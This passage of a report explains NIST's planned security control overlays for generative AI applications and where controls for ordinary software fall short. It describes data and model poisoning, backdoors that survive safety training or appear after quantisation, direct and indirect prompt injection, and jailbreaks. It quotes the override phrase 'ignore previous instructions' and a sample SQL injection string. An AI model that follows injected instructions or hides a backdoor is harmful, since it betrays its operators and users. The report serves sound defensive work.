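# Security Overlays for Generative AI Applications

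## What a control overlay is, and what a generative AI application is made of

A security control overlay is a published set of changes to a standard catalogue of safeguards, written for one kind of system so that everyone who runs such a system can start from the same adjustments. Generative AI applications, such as chatbots and image generators, are one such kind. They use a model that has learned patterns from a large body of data to produce new text or pictures on request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the catalogue. Federal agencies must draw their minimum safeguards from it, and private organisations may use it. Since 2025, NIST has been working on overlays for AI systems, including generative ones, in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current official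 term for AI.

### From catalogue to overlay

Information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people not entitled to it. An investment firm's chatbot fails at this if one client can get the chatbot to reveal another client's holdings. Integrity means protecting information from improper changes, such as an outsider editing an earnings report that the chatbot quotes. Availability means that information and services are usable when people need them. The chatbot loses availability while a flood of junk requests ties it up.

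How much protection such a system needs depends on the harm a failure would do. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199) has organisations judge that harm separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's glossary entry *potential impact* gives the scale. Impact is low if the organisation could expect a limited adverse effect on its operations, its assets or individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The system as a whole takes the highest of its three ratings. If the firm decides that a leak of holdings or a falsified report would do serious harm, but a day offline only limited harm, the chatbot is a moderate-impact system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) calls this rule the "high water mark" and justifies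 it on the grounds that one kind of failure can lead to another. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password (a loss of confidentiality) can then rewrite the chatbot's instructions (a loss of integrity).

The safeguards themselves are in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Each is a technical or organisational control with a code, a short statement of what the organisation must do, and an explanation. A useful example is AC-6, least privilege, which limits users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the access that their assigned tasks require. A chatbot that fetches a file for a client is such a process.

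AC-6 has ten control enhancements, which are optional additions that strengthen it. Under AC-6(9), for instance, the organisation logs every use of a privileged function, such as changing who may access what. AC-6(7) calls for a periodic review of users' privileges but doesn't specify how often or for which users. These blanks are called parameters, and someone has to fill them in before the requirement is definite.

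No organisation applies the whole catalogue. NIST draws three baselines from it, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. The moderate baseline also includes AC-6(7) and AC-6(9), while AC-6(3), on privileged commands sent over a network, is only in the high baseline. AC-6(8), which stops chosen software from running with greater privileges than the person using it, is in no baseline. NIST points out that without this restriction, the person may indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned. The same risk arises with a chatbot that searches every file in a firm on behalf of a client entitled to see only three. The moderate baseline therefore omits an enhancement that a chatbot's operator (the organisation that runs it, whether or not it built the model) could well want.

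Operators deal with such gaps by tailoring, which means adapting the baseline to their system. The investment firm might add AC-6(8), require the review in AC-6(7) every three months, and let the chatbot inherit some access controls from the company-wide login system. It might also drop CP-2(1), a contingency-planning enhancement, because it serves only availability, which the firm rated low. Where a control can't work as written, the firm may substitute a compensating control that gives comparable protection. NIST expects the firm to record a reason for every control it removes and to get approval from the responsible officials.

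An overlay tailors a baseline of controls in a way that many organisations can reuse. NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* states that an overlay can add, modify or remove controls, explain how a control applies to a particular technology, and set parameter values. An overlay can be stricter or looser than the baseline, according to NIST's glossary entry *overlay*. Each operator still has to fit the overlay to its own system.

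NIST has not yet published its overlay for generative AI, so the last step in the AC-6 example comes from a related overlay. A draft outline by NIST (2026) covers predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. It leaves the AC-6 requirement unchanged and revises only the discussion, which now extends least privilege to models, AI agents and pipelines (the automated chains of steps that prepare data and train a model). The discussion says organisations should consider giving each training pipeline, each service that runs a finished model and each monitoring program its own identity, and restricting service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. An intruder who took over the monitoring program would then not also gain access to the training data.

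Elsewhere the same outline goes beyond explaining controls and proposes specific values for them. RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, leaves the scanning frequency blank. NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that each organisation still has to set from its own risk assessment. The outline also adds SC-7(10), on preventing the removal of data from a system, which the moderate baseline omits.

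### One request through a chatbot

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, includes an example that shows most of a chatbot's parts. A user asks a financial assistant for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020.

The application adds other text to that question before sending it to the model. The system prompt goes before the question and contains the operator's standing instructions, which here tell the model to be a helpful and concise financial assistant. A search program then looks through a document store for passages related to the question and copies the best matches, in this case ACME's announcement of its results, into the request. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application also includes earlier messages, which the model needs to tell whose cash flow is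 meant when the user follows up by asking about "their operating cash flow". Everything the model receives for one response is its context, and instructions and documents arrive in it through the same channel.

The model in this case is a large language model. It breaks the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, often many billions of them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a typical training sequence. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge quantity of low-quality internet text. They then train it on a much smaller set of model answers. Finally, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers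 as those people would, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Developers also use these later rounds, known as fine-tuning, to try to curb harmful output. A model can reproduce some training examples from its weights, which is called memorisation, even though the weights are not a database of the training text.

The firm running the chatbot has usually done little or none of this training. It may download a model whose developer has released the weights, or pay to send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. This choice determines which safeguards the firm controls. If it downloads the weights, it must protect them itself and can inspect or alter them. If it pays for access, it has no access to the weights or the original training data, and it relies on the developer and the contract terms to protect them.

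An output filter may check the answer before it reaches anyone. Some filters look for fixed patterns such as account numbers, and others are models that judge whether a text is acceptable. The application then displays the answer or passes it to other software. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a model's output may fill in part of a web page or form a command that another program executes with nobody watching. In an agent, a system in which the model chooses and uses tools to carry out a task, the application adds the results of such commands to the context and the cycle repeats.

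The last component is the log. Operators record requests and answers, often with the retrieved passages, to find faults, calculate bills and investigate abuse. The log is therefore a second copy of the conversation, and perhaps of the confidential documents behind it, stored in a place with its own access list. So the operator has to protect the prompts (both the user's and the system prompt), the document store and the logs, as well as the weights and any training data of its own.

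### One request through an image generator

The outer parts of an image generator are much the same, but the model in the middle works differently. If a user types "a red bicycle against a stone wall", a text encoder, itself a trained model, converts the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. These go to a diffusion model, which starts from a picture of random noise. At each step, the diffusion model uses the encoded prompt to estimate which part of the current picture is noise, and the program removes some of it. Early steps set the rough layout, later steps fill in the detail, and the picture is usually finished after a few dozen steps.

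Developers train the model to do this by adding known amounts of noise to captioned images and adjusting the weights until the model's estimate of the noise is close to what they added. Many systems run the whole process on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then expands the result to full size. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different image each time unless the operator fixes the random seed.

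An image filter then checks the finished picture, typically with a classifier, a model that scores it for categories such as nudity or violence. The filter blocks the picture if a score passes a threshold. Many operators also check the prompt before generating the picture. The threshold is an engineering parameter, and it could also become a parameter in the overlay sense if an overlay set its value. Display and logging follow, as in a chatbot.

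The assets are somewhat different for an image generator. The training data consists of captioned pictures, many from the web and some showing identifiable people. The weights belong to at least two models, the encoder and the diffusion model, so there is more than one file to verify and protect. There may be no document store, but users often upload photographs for the system to alter, and those photographs can end up in the logs along with the results.

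### Where attacks come in

Risks to both kinds of application arise at three stages. Training covers collecting data and making or fine-tuning the model. Deployment covers the running system, including its prompts, document store, logs and computing capacity. Outputs are what the model sends to a person or another program. This report separates outputs from deployment for convenience, because output filters act at a different point from access controls on a document store and fail in different ways. Other sources divide the stages differently. Vassilev and colleagues count the handling of outputs as part of deployment, and NIST's predictive AI outline has maintenance as its third stage.

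Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by what they can control. Some control training data, meaning they can insert or alter part of what a model learns from. This allows data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The poisoned behaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. An attacker can poison a model trained on web pages without breaking into any system, since anyone can publish a web page.

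Control of the model means being able to change its weights, either through a public fine-tuning service or because the developer has released them. An attacker with this control can plant a backdoor and offer the backdoored model to others (model poisoning), or remove the model's trained refusals for private use.

An attacker with control of resources can change something the model reads while it runs, such as a document or a web page. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which text hidden in the resource gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions. For example, anyone who can edit ACME's results announcement can attack the financial assistant this way without opening a conversation with it. A job applicant can do the same to a chatbot that is asked to summarize their CV.

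Query access is the ability to send requests. It is enough for direct prompt injection, where the user's own input overrides the operator's instructions, and for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer or operator has forbidden. Attackers also use it to extract the system prompt or to reconstruct a model from its answers. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim in a stated test, and this rate can depend on how much access the test allowed. Some services return only a single answer, while others also reveal the probability of each token or let the caller adjust how the model chooses among tokens, which gives an attacker more information or control. An operator can limit query access and monitor its use, but can't withhold it altogether because every legitimate user has it.

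## How NIST is building an overlay for generative AI

NIST announced its AI overlays on 14 August 2025 with a short concept paper proposing which ones to write. NIST (2025) named five subjects: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents working together, and controls for AI developers. According to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a bulletin announcing the paper, feedback at a NIST workshop on AI and cybersecurity led the institute to plan guidelines that focus on implementation and build on existing frameworks.

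The project's premise is fairly conservative. In the webinar *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) argued that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for other software, and that many organisations already have SP 800-53 controls in place. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) has a different emphasis, quoting the concept paper on risks "distinct from traditional software" in model integrity, training data and misuse. Both views can be true if the new risks are few and existing controls can be adapted to address them, which an overlay has to determine for each control.

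### Promised dates and what appeared

NIST gives its deadlines in US federal fiscal years. Fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. NIST first planned to write one overlay at a time, publish a draft of the first early in fiscal year 2026, and hold a workshop by the end of December.

The workshop took place on 14 January 2026, two weeks late. NIST brought an annotated outline for predictive AI, with section headings, notes on each section's contents, and eleven sample entries. The outline also set a new schedule for a series of NIST Interagency Reports (NISTIRs). Generative AI, which had been use case 1 in the webinar, became third in the series as NISTIR 8605B, after an overview volume and the predictive AI overlay.

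The right-hand column below follows the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as it stood on 2 December 2026.

| What NIST planned | Due | State on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public draft of a first overlay | Early in fiscal year 2026 | Annotated outline only, 8 January 2026 |
| Public workshop | October to December 2025 | Took place on 14 January 2026 |
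| Draft of NISTIR 8605, overview and method | By the end of June 2026 | No draft listed |
| Draft of NISTIR 8605A, predictive AI | By the end of June 2026 | No draft listed; sample entries in the outline |
| Draft of NISTIR 8605B, generative AI | During 2026 or 2027 | No draft listed |
| Drafts of 8605C (developers) and 8605D (agents) | During 2026 or 2027 | No draft listed |
| Final versions of all volumes | 2027, if resources allow | Not yet due |

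In August 2026 the workshop's organisers published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). NIST's abstract for the report still describes the overlays as in development. On 20 October NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to COSIS, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so the January outline still has the old name.

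None of this proves that the project has stalled, but NIST seems unlikely to publish a final overlay for generative AI in 2027. Two other volumes are ahead of it in the queue, both more than five months overdue, and every draft needs a public comment period and then a revision.

Each sample entry cites attacks by their codes in the 2025 taxonomy, which is being revised while the project is under way. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the new edition, SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on AI agents, which have a separate index. The overlay writers will have to check the old codes against the new edition. Apostol Vassilev, who co-presented the webinar, co-wrote both editions, which should make this easier.

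### What the generative overlay would cover

The proposed use case is much narrower than generative AI as a whole. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe it as "internal business augmentation" by internal users, with summarising and data analysis as examples. In variant A the organisation hosts a large language model on its own premises, and in variant B a third party hosts it. Both variants use retrieval and may draw on the organisation's own data, the web, or both, which gives six possible arrangements.

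This use case excludes the investment firm's chatbot for clients, but it would include the same model if the firm gave it to its own analysts. The restriction removes one kind of attacker, the anonymous member of the public with query access. Disloyal employees and outsiders who have stolen an employee's password remain threats. In the four arrangements that retrieve from the web, anyone who can publish a page that the search program might fetch is also a threat, since the page can carry an indirect prompt injection.

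NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* mentions image generation only where it repeats the general definition of generative AI as AI that creates new content such as text, images, audio and video. The use case itself concerns a language model with retrieval, and the project page labels it "Assistant/Large Language Model". The use case doesn't mention diffusion models, image filters or the photographs that users upload. So the operator of an image generator, like the operator of a public chatbot, could take many controls from the planned overlay but would have to do its own risk assessment for the rest.

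NIST may still widen the scope. Between the concept paper and the outline, it merged its four predictive use cases into two. In one of them, a model screens job applicants' CVs, which come from outsiders, any of whom could be an attacker, so NIST is evidently prepared to cover that situation.

### From a use case to a list of controls

Choosing the use case is the first of four steps in Pillitteri and Vassilev's method. They assume that the organisation already has a security programme, has stated how much risk it will tolerate, and has some way of checking that its controls work.

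The next step is to assess risk in the usual terms of threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact, and to identify what is unique to the generative use case. The webinar named thirteen example risks without describing them. The table groups them by the stage at which the failure happens and lists the property each one most directly harms.

| Stage | Risk | What happens | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
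| Training | Data poisoning | An attacker corrupts what the model learns from | Integrity; availability if the model becomes useless |
| Training | Targeted poisoning | Corrupted data makes the model fail on chosen inputs | Integrity |
| Training | Backdoor poisoning | The model misbehaves when a trigger appears | Integrity |
| Training | Model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the model itself | Integrity; availability if performance collapses |
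| Deployment | Prompt injection | A user's input overrides the operator's instructions | Integrity |
| Deployment | Indirect prompt injection | Text in a document or web page does the same | Integrity, often confidentiality |
| Deployment | Leaking information from user interactions | What a user tells the application reaches someone else | Confidentiality |
| Deployment | Compromise of connected resources | An attacker reaches files or programs through the application | Any of the three |
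| Outputs | Data extraction | Answers reveal confidential data | Confidentiality |
| Outputs | Training data attacks | Answers reproduce training examples | Confidentiality |
| Outputs | Membership inference | Answers show whether a given record was in the training data | Confidentiality |
| Outputs | Prompt extraction | Answers reveal the system prompt | Confidentiality |
| Outputs | Misaligned outputs | The model produces content the operator didn't intend | Integrity |

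Two of these rows involve some guesswork. The slide lists "misaligned objects", presumably a slip for "outputs". "Training data attacks" could mean tampering with training data or extracting it from the model, but extraction seems likelier because poisoning has its own entries. Some of the thirteen risks also overlap. For instance, backdoor and targeted poisoning are usually forms of data poisoning, and indirect prompt injection is a form of prompt injection.

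The list doesn't include resource exhaustion, in which an attacker sends requests designed to use up the operator's computing capacity or run up its bill. It covers availability only as a side effect of something else. The omission was probably an oversight, since NIST offered the list only as examples. The question itself might explain it, because flooding a service with requests isn't unique to generative AI and the catalogue already has a control for it, SC-5 (denial-of-service protection). But the January outline proposes SC-5 for the predictive overlay and works out one of its enhancements in detail.

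In the third step NIST picks controls for each risk and tailors them. Pillitteri and Vassilev took model poisoning as their illustration, which they defined as intentional corruption of a model to create incorrect behaviour, introduce biases, plant hidden backdoors or degrade performance. They matched eleven controls and enhancements to it:

- AC-6 (least privilege) limits who and what can write to the model's files.
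- CM-2 and CM-3 have the organisation record an approved configuration and control any change to it.
- SC-28 protects stored information, and SC-32 separates parts of the system from one another.
- SI-3 looks for malicious code, and SI-4 monitors the system for attacks.
- SI-7 and its enhancement SI-7(1) detect unauthorised changes by means of integrity checks.
- SI-10 tests whether inputs are valid.
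- SR-3 deals with weaknesses in the supply chain, which includes the place a model was downloaded from.

NIST labelled the example notional and ended its list of eleven controls with an ellipsis to show that it was incomplete. It also named the usual tailoring methods but did not apply any of them to those controls.

The last step is a gap analysis, in which the organisation compares the selected controls with those it already has. For model poisoning, this is the most important step, because the moderate baseline in NIST's 2020 baselines document already includes ten of the eleven selected controls, all except SC-32. A firm that compared only the control codes would conclude that it had almost nothing to do.

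Pillitteri and Vassilev warned against reading the comparison that way, noting that organisations don't apply every control to every component. Suppose the investment firm has downloaded a model for its analysts. Every night a program compares the operating system's files with a list of known good versions, so the firm can fairly claim to have implemented SI-7(1). But if the program skips the folder that holds the model's weights, someone could poison the model by replacing them without setting off an alarm.

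### One entry from the outline

The January outline shows the format in which an operator would receive the results of this work. Each entry lists the control's code and name, whether the moderate baseline includes it, the stages of the AI life cycle to which it applies, any assumptions, the tailoring, and the codes of the relevant attacks. Tailoring can mean a parameter value, a change to the control's wording or its discussion (the explanation printed under the requirement), or pointers to related controls and further reading.

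This is a condensed version of the outline's entry for SC-5(3). NIST wrote the entry for predictive AI, but it is also the outline's closest match to the attack missing from the webinar's list.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | SC-5(3), Denial-of-Service Protection: Detection and Monitoring |
| In the moderate baseline | No |
| Life-cycle phases | Model deployment; model maintenance |
| Assumptions | IT services already provide protection against denial of service |
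| Change to the requirement | None |
| Parameters | None set |
| Change to the discussion | Watch for activity outside known parameters and performance thresholds, and treat it as a possible attack; make sure the model doesn't deny service to itself through uncontrolled rounds of updating |
| Attack code | NISTAML.031 |

Some of this is useful, since a security team used to guarding web servers might not think of a model exhausting its computing capacity by retraining without limit. But SC-5(3) has blanks for the monitoring tools and the resources to watch, and the entry fills in neither. The attack code is also odd, because it appears again under SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing the removal of data, among codes that all concern information leaks. This may be a mistake, or NIST may have been thinking of the stream of queries someone sends to copy a model.

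None of the outline's eleven sample entries rewrites a requirement. All of them revise the discussion, and only one (RA-5, on vulnerability scanning) sets a parameter. In SP 800-53, assessors test the requirement, while the discussion is there for organisations to use as they need. Under the new discussion for SA-15(1), on quality metrics for development, models "are not expected to be deployed" unless they meet the organisation's metrics. That reads like a rule, but it binds nobody because it is in the discussion. Pillitteri and Vassilev had named guidance that assessors can apply consistently as one of the needs behind the project, and these samples suggest that NIST is still some way from meeting it.

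The outline lists another 48 controls and enhancements for possible inclusion, among them SI-15 (output filtering) and SR-4 (provenance, the record of where a component came from). NIST's slides for the January meeting, *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), call these the "parking lot". NIST asked participants whether an overlay becomes too long to use beyond some "magic number" of controls, and whether risks that SP 800-53 handles badly belong in an overlay, in the catalogue itself or in a companion document.

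### Voluntary use

The overlays are voluntary, and NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. Any interested group can also write an overlay. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, for example, has one for high-value assets.

There is a good case for leaving the choice to the operator when the technology changes this quickly. But a customer would learn very little from a firm's claim that it follows the NIST overlay, because two firms could both say so truthfully and have hardly any controls in common. The customer would need to see which entries the firm had adopted and how it had completed the parts left open.

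Using the overlays may not stay voluntary. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, written for companies affected by a different NIST draft, says that federal procurement rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, as does FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators, agencies and plaintiffs might come to treat a nonbinding NIST document on AI as a de facto benchmark, though that document is not one of the overlays. The overlays could become mandatory more easily than most guidance because they are made of SP 800-53 controls. An agency whose contracts already require SP 800-53 could require an overlay by adding a line.

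### The moderate baseline as a starting point

NIST also assumes that the AI system is a moderate-impact system and the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline, nearly 300 controls and enhancements. NIST didn't include this assumption in the webinar but added it in the January outline, where it said in a footnote that it would revisit the assumption. At the workshop, NIST asked participants whether the baseline captures the risks of AI systems at all, and what it might use instead.

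The assumption keeps the overlay short. Without it, NIST would have to repeat hundreds of controls on matters such as passwords, backups and locked doors, and the AI-specific ones would be hard to find among them. The assumption adds no work for federal agencies, which already have to start from a baseline.

Assuming a moderate baseline is harder to defend in other cases. Six of the eleven sample entries are enhancements from outside the moderate baseline, and each strengthens a base control inside it. A small company that has never worked through the baseline would lack the controls these enhancements are meant to strengthen. Such companies are part of the audience. NIST reports that participants at the January workshop stressed the need for implementation-level resources, especially for smaller organisations. A hospital whose chatbot could do severe harm by leaking records has a high-impact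 system, and would need the high baseline beneath the overlay.

As the gap analysis shows, a control can count as "implemented" when it covers the login server and the laptops but not the model weights or the document store. NIST seems to recognise this, because the other five sample entries take controls already in the moderate baseline and rewrite them to mention models and pipelines, which would be unnecessary if having the baseline in place were enough. Each entry could instead name the few baseline controls it depends on and have the operator confirm that each one covers the model. The entries would be longer, but a company without the full baseline could use them.

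### Other sets of controls

An operator who can't wait for NISTIR 8605B can consult other guidance. The US defence department has a tailoring guide for AI systems, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) has its AI Controls Matrix, and the European standards organisation ETSI has the standard EN 304 223. NIST has also drafted SP 800-239, which covers the data centres that AI runs in, a layer below the applications.

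The closest comparison is another NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), came out on 16 December 2025. It has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first shares subject matter with the overlays.

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) follows the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security across an organisation. One outcome is that stored data is protected. For each outcome, the Profile adds AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority from 1 to 3, which helps a security chief decide what to fund first. An overlay entry on stored data would instead name the control SC-28 and explain how it applies to a file of weights or a store of retrieved documents,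 which is more useful to the engineer configuring the storage.

The Profile is unfinished but further along than the overlays. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on it through the workshop and the public comment period, and held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. In mid-November, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". Workshop participants had asked NIST to keep overly specific guidelines out of the Profile because they would date too quickly. Specific guidelines still need to be written, and for a generative AI application NIST has so far published a use case, the names of thirteen risks and one notional example.

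## Where controls for ordinary software fall short

NIST has taken two positions on whether controls for ordinary software are enough for AI systems. In the webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev started from the premise that AI systems need "largely" the same controls as other software. In the taxonomy of attacks, published six months earlier, Vassilev and colleagues had written that the statistical nature of machine learning opens it to attacks "beyond the threats faced by traditional software systems". They concluded that defenders would need to combine methods from machine learning research with established practice for secure software.

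The taxonomy deliberately leaves out conventional attacks on the platforms that AI runs on, whereas the webinar covered whole systems, which consist mostly of such platforms.

The advice that controls for ordinary software largely carry over could still be bad, because a control that doesn't carry over may be the one that would have stopped an attack. A trained model has four properties that each undermine a particular control.

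### Instructions and data share one channel

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose the investment firm's website lets clients look up their holdings by account number, and a programmer builds the query by pasting in whatever the client types:

`SELECT * FROM holdings WHERE account = '...'`

A client who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's holdings. The proper fix for this attack, called SQL injection, is the parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a blank in it, `WHERE account = ?`, and the database parses it. The program supplies the client's text only after that, as the value for the blank. The database then searches for an account with that name, finds none and returns nothing. SP 800-53 covers injection prevention in control enhancement SI-10(6),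 whose discussion recommends parameterised interfaces.

Prompts have no enforced separation between instructions and data. An application can keep its own instructions and a retrieved document in separate fields and put markers around the document, but the model receives all of it, including the markers, as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text inside the markers. Models usually do so, but this is a learned tendency that their architecture does not enforce.

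David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two is dangerous. Developers who know how SQL injection was solved expect a similar solution for prompt injection, and he thinks there may never be one. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary one, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less damaging. He concludes that an organisation that can't accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a model for that job.

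David C also passes on a simple design rule: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant that summarises emails from strangers would then have no access to the payments system, whatever the emails told it to do. (Measured attack success rates, and the defences that lower them, come in a later section.)

The argument about mechanism seems right for current models. The prediction is less certain, since somebody may yet build a model with a separate channel for instructions, and he says only that a full fix "may never" come. He does keep one part of the comparison with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He expects something similar if firms build generative AI into everything before they think about prompt injection.

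NIST used the SQL comparison a month later, in its outline for predictive AI. Under SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking input for system-level commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". A system command is easy to spot in a stream of sensor readings. NIST was not making a claim about prompts, since the attack listed in that entry is model poisoning.

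Copying that sentence into the generative overlay would be a mistake. A program can recognise SQL by its fixed grammar, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary request in English, Portuguese or another language. David C points out that blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" offers little protection, because an attacker can keep rewording the request. Even for SQL, detecting suspicious input is the weaker defence.

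More usefully, NIST also observes in the SI-10(6) entry that a command which can't run still shows that someone is probing the system. David C likewise recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. The outline doesn't list SI-10(6) as a candidate control, but it would be worth including in a generative overlay. It still protects the database wherever a model's answer fills a blank in a query, even though it can't protect the prompt.

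### Nobody wrote the behaviour down

If an ordinary banking program refuses transfers above a limit, the limit is in its code, where a reviewer can find it. Two controls depend on this. RA-5 requires organisations to scan for known vulnerabilities. SA-11 requires developers to test their work, and its enhancements add code analysis and manual review.

A language model's backdoor is in its weights, and the code that runs the model is much the same with or without it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software. They add that a poisoned model can keep its hidden behaviour through later safety training, and they cite theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect, though nobody had yet shown these to be practical.

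Scanning is still useful for finding outdated libraries, and it can find malicious code packed into a model file. NIST's outline sensibly proposes that organisations adapt their scanning to machine learning frameworks and "model artifacts". But a clean scan doesn't show how the model will answer when a client asks about someone else's account.

An operator has to run a model and examine its output to learn how it behaves. Since nobody can try every possible prompt, tests can only estimate how often a behaviour occurs, and the estimates hold only for the version tested. Even quantisation can make them invalid. This technique stores each weight with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 32, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once someone quantises it by a standard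 method. A firm that tests only the original could therefore deploy a harmful quantised copy without knowing it.

This also complicates CM-4 (impact analyses), which has organisations examine a change before making it. Reviewers of ordinary software can often approve a small change with little analysis. For predictive models, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter behaviour, and the same caution seems reasonable when an operator rewords a chatbot's system prompt. With a hosted model, the provider may change the weights without any change to the operator's files.

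### Flaws without an exact patch

SI-2 (flaw remediation) requires organisations to correct flaws, test updates for effectiveness and side effects, and install security updates within a set time. It suits flaws that someone can locate. Correcting the faulty account query removes the flaw for every client, and an assessor can check that the new version is running.

If the firm's chatbot reveals its system prompt whenever a user asks for it in French, the firm can fine-tune the model on examples of refusing. Requests in French will then mostly fail, but a request for the prompt as a poem may still work, and the chatbot may start refusing to translate ordinary documents. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that many other behaviours also depend on, so side effects could appear anywhere, and the test for them that SI-2 requires has to cover the whole model.

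Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, as long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Such a prompt may be hard to find, though, and making the search longer and more expensive still helps because many attackers will give up.

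An output filter avoids retraining, but it makes errors of its own. If the filter is itself a model, attackers can target it too, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it checks. A strict filter also blocks legitimate answers. More generally, Vassilev and colleagues write that a system tuned to resist attack may be less accurate, and the operator may have to choose how much of one to give up for the other. Ordinary patches can have drawbacks too, but they rarely require a security team to decide how much worse the product may become or to report a flaw as 95% fixed.

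An overlay could adapt SI-2 by requiring a target rate, a deadline for reaching it, and a limit on how far other behaviour may deteriorate. It could also specify interim steps for the operator, such as disconnecting the tool that makes the flaw dangerous.

### Access rights end at training

Under AC-3 (access enforcement), a system gives people access only to information they are authorised to see. This is routine for a document store, where each client letter has a list of people who may open it and the application checks the list at every request.

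If the firm fine-tunes a model on ten thousand client letters, the lists can't be applied to individual letters within the model. Training adjusts the same weights for all ten thousand, so no portion of the weights belongs to one letter. Everyone with access to the model uses weights that every letter helped to shape. The model may never reproduce most of the letters, and a later section covers how often models do. But if it does reproduce one, AC-3 can't be enforced, because the model holds no separate record of that letter whose permissions could be checked.

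Vassilev and colleagues note that cryptographic methods can keep data secret throughout training, but the finished model may still leak it to people who query it. Deleting the original letter doesn't help either, because the model's weights don't change. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods to remove particular material from a trained model, but others have extracted data that a model had supposedly unlearned. Retraining the model without the letter does work, if the firm can afford it.

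The firm has roughly two choices. It can treat the whole model as a single confidential document, open only to people entitled to read everything in its training data. Or it can keep restricted letters out of training and let the application retrieve them when someone asks, so that AC-3 can be used again. The second is usually better, as long as the application checks the user's rights before it puts a letter in the context. Once the letter is there, the user can sometimes get it back word for word just by asking.

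### What carries over

Most of a generative AI application is ordinary software. A client's question passes through a login page, a web server, a network, a document store and a log, and attackers can target any of these in the usual ways. Identity checks still establish who is asking, patching still fixes vulnerabilities in the web server, and encryption still protects data on a stolen disk, including model weights and conversations.

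Some of these controls matter more than before, because they work whatever the model does. If the firm's network lets the chatbot's server connect only to approved addresses, an injected instruction to send holdings to any other address will fail even if the model follows it. David C recommends relying on fixed rules like this, which sit outside the model and limit what the system can do, rather than on attempts to keep malicious text out. The catalogue already includes such rules, for example AC-6 (least privilege) and SC-7 (boundary protection).

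This is a good argument for the webinar's position. The four properties mainly weaken controls that prevent or repair a fault in the model. Controls that limit the harm from a fault still work fairly well, though an operator may have to put them in new places, such as between the model and its tools.

### What the records show

Most recorded security flaws in AI software are ordinary ones, which is consistent with the webinar. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used for AI. Five researchers reviewed each vulnerability to determine whether an attack depended on a language model doing something.

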